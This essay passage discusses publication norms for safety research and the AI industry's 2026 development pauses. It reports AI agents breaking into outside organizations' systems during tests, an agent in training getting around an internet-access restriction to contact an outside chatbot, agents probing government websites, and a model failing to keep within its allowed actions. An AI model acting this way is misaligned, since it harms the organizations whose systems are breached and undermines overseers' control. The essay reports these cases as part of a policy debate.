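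Private sharing suits the researcher whose method both detects concealment and makes training cheaper, since a few safety teams would get most of its benefit. According to the 2024 appeal, no system for such sharing existed. One critic suggested small groups that stay together long enough for members to trust each other. They would discuss results internally, then consider releasing them gradually. Kwa's experience suggests that such a group should agree in advance on what counts as a secret. A rule that covers a specific method is easier to follow than one that covers a way of thinking, which leaves people unsure whether they may say anything.

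Delay helps mainly when someone expects to learn something in the meantime. Staged release works better for a model than for an idea, because a company can release a weaker version of the model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but readers who see half of an idea may guess the rest.

Case-by-case review can choose among all of these. Byrnes considers it far superior to blanket policies, despite the stress. But a blanket rule leaves less room for self-deception, an advantage he doesn't mention. A researcher who wants to publish can usually think of a reason why a particular paper is harmless. A colleague who gains nothing from the paper could review it instead, though that adds one more person who might leak it.

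People have debated these options most thoroughly for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Soares supported this research but encouraged researchers to keep it closed to the extent that it could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, wrote that a researcher can choose another subject, choose a safer part of interpretability, or go ahead carefully and decide who may see what.

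Those who favor publishing reply that interpretability may show when a model is plotting against its users, and that the people building the models most need to know where to look. A small group that talks to nobody can't get every leading company to adopt its safety methods. Another commenter compared withholding such work to refusing to build steering wheels and airbags because they make cars better. The analogy is imperfect because understanding how a model computes something might help people build more capable models, while a steering wheel doesn't help anyone design a faster engine.

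Much therefore depends on whether researchers will understand models well enough to check them before they understand them well enough to improve them. Nobody knows, and the answer may differ between findings. One commenter who thought that safety research as a whole had contributed almost nothing to capabilities said some interpretability work might be an exception, because engineers could use it. That is a reason to review interpretability more carefully than other fields, but not to close it, because a reviewer can tell a paper on how to recognize deception from one on why one design learns faster than another, even though both can count as interpretability.

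### When companies stop

A company's promise of restraint can cover far more work than any researcher's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs at each level of danger, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

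A company that is well ahead of its rivals can pause to make its system safer and still be first. If it is level with them, pausing puts it behind, and the most advanced system may then come from a less careful developer.

However, the new condition removes the promise when people would most want it, which is when companies are close together and in a hurry. A company also has an interest in how it judges its own lead. An unconditional promise to stop can also influence competitors in a way that a conditional one can't, because, as in the race model, they have less reason to rush if they know that Anthropic will stop. No one knows whether they would have slowed down, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before anyone could observe a long pause under it.

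Later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, specifically reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The company still began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

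Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It continued to release models, including Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day after that announcement.

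OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India tied this pause to the September 20 incident, while the Associated Press tied it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

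These events show that a company in a race can stop. Two leading companies halted valuable work though no law forced them to, and OpenAI did so more than once. The events also count against the advice that everyone who worries about AI should leave such companies, since a company can't act on a failed safety test unless somebody there runs the test and reports the result. But both companies paused only particular kinds of work, and they did so after their own systems had misbehaved, when continuing could have led to further break-ins and legal trouble. Their pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

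We also cannot learn from the pauses whether stopping makes catastrophe less likely. Carlsmith's range for the reduction in risk from a year's delay was 0.1 to 1 percentage points. At the top of that range, a two-week pause by the whole industry would lower the risk by about 0.04 points, which is too little for anyone to detect, and a partial pause at one company would do less. It would be easier to find out whether the new safeguards prevented further incidents, and a company could publish figures on that. But it would still be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pause and how much from safeguards that engineers could have added while training continued.

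Several people in the industry now want companies to slow down together. A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for joint restraint, and on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. That is consistent with its February policy, because admitting evaluators weakens a company's position much less than slowing down alone. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models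 over safety and security concerns.

By early November, MIRI was describing calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown as a sign that the global conversation had begun. In a memo updated on October 13, MIRI also collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, and argued that China has been signaling a willingness to take part in global AI governance since at least 2017. Such Chinese statements are easy to make, but they matter to any company that would pause if its competitors did, because some of those competitors are Chinese.
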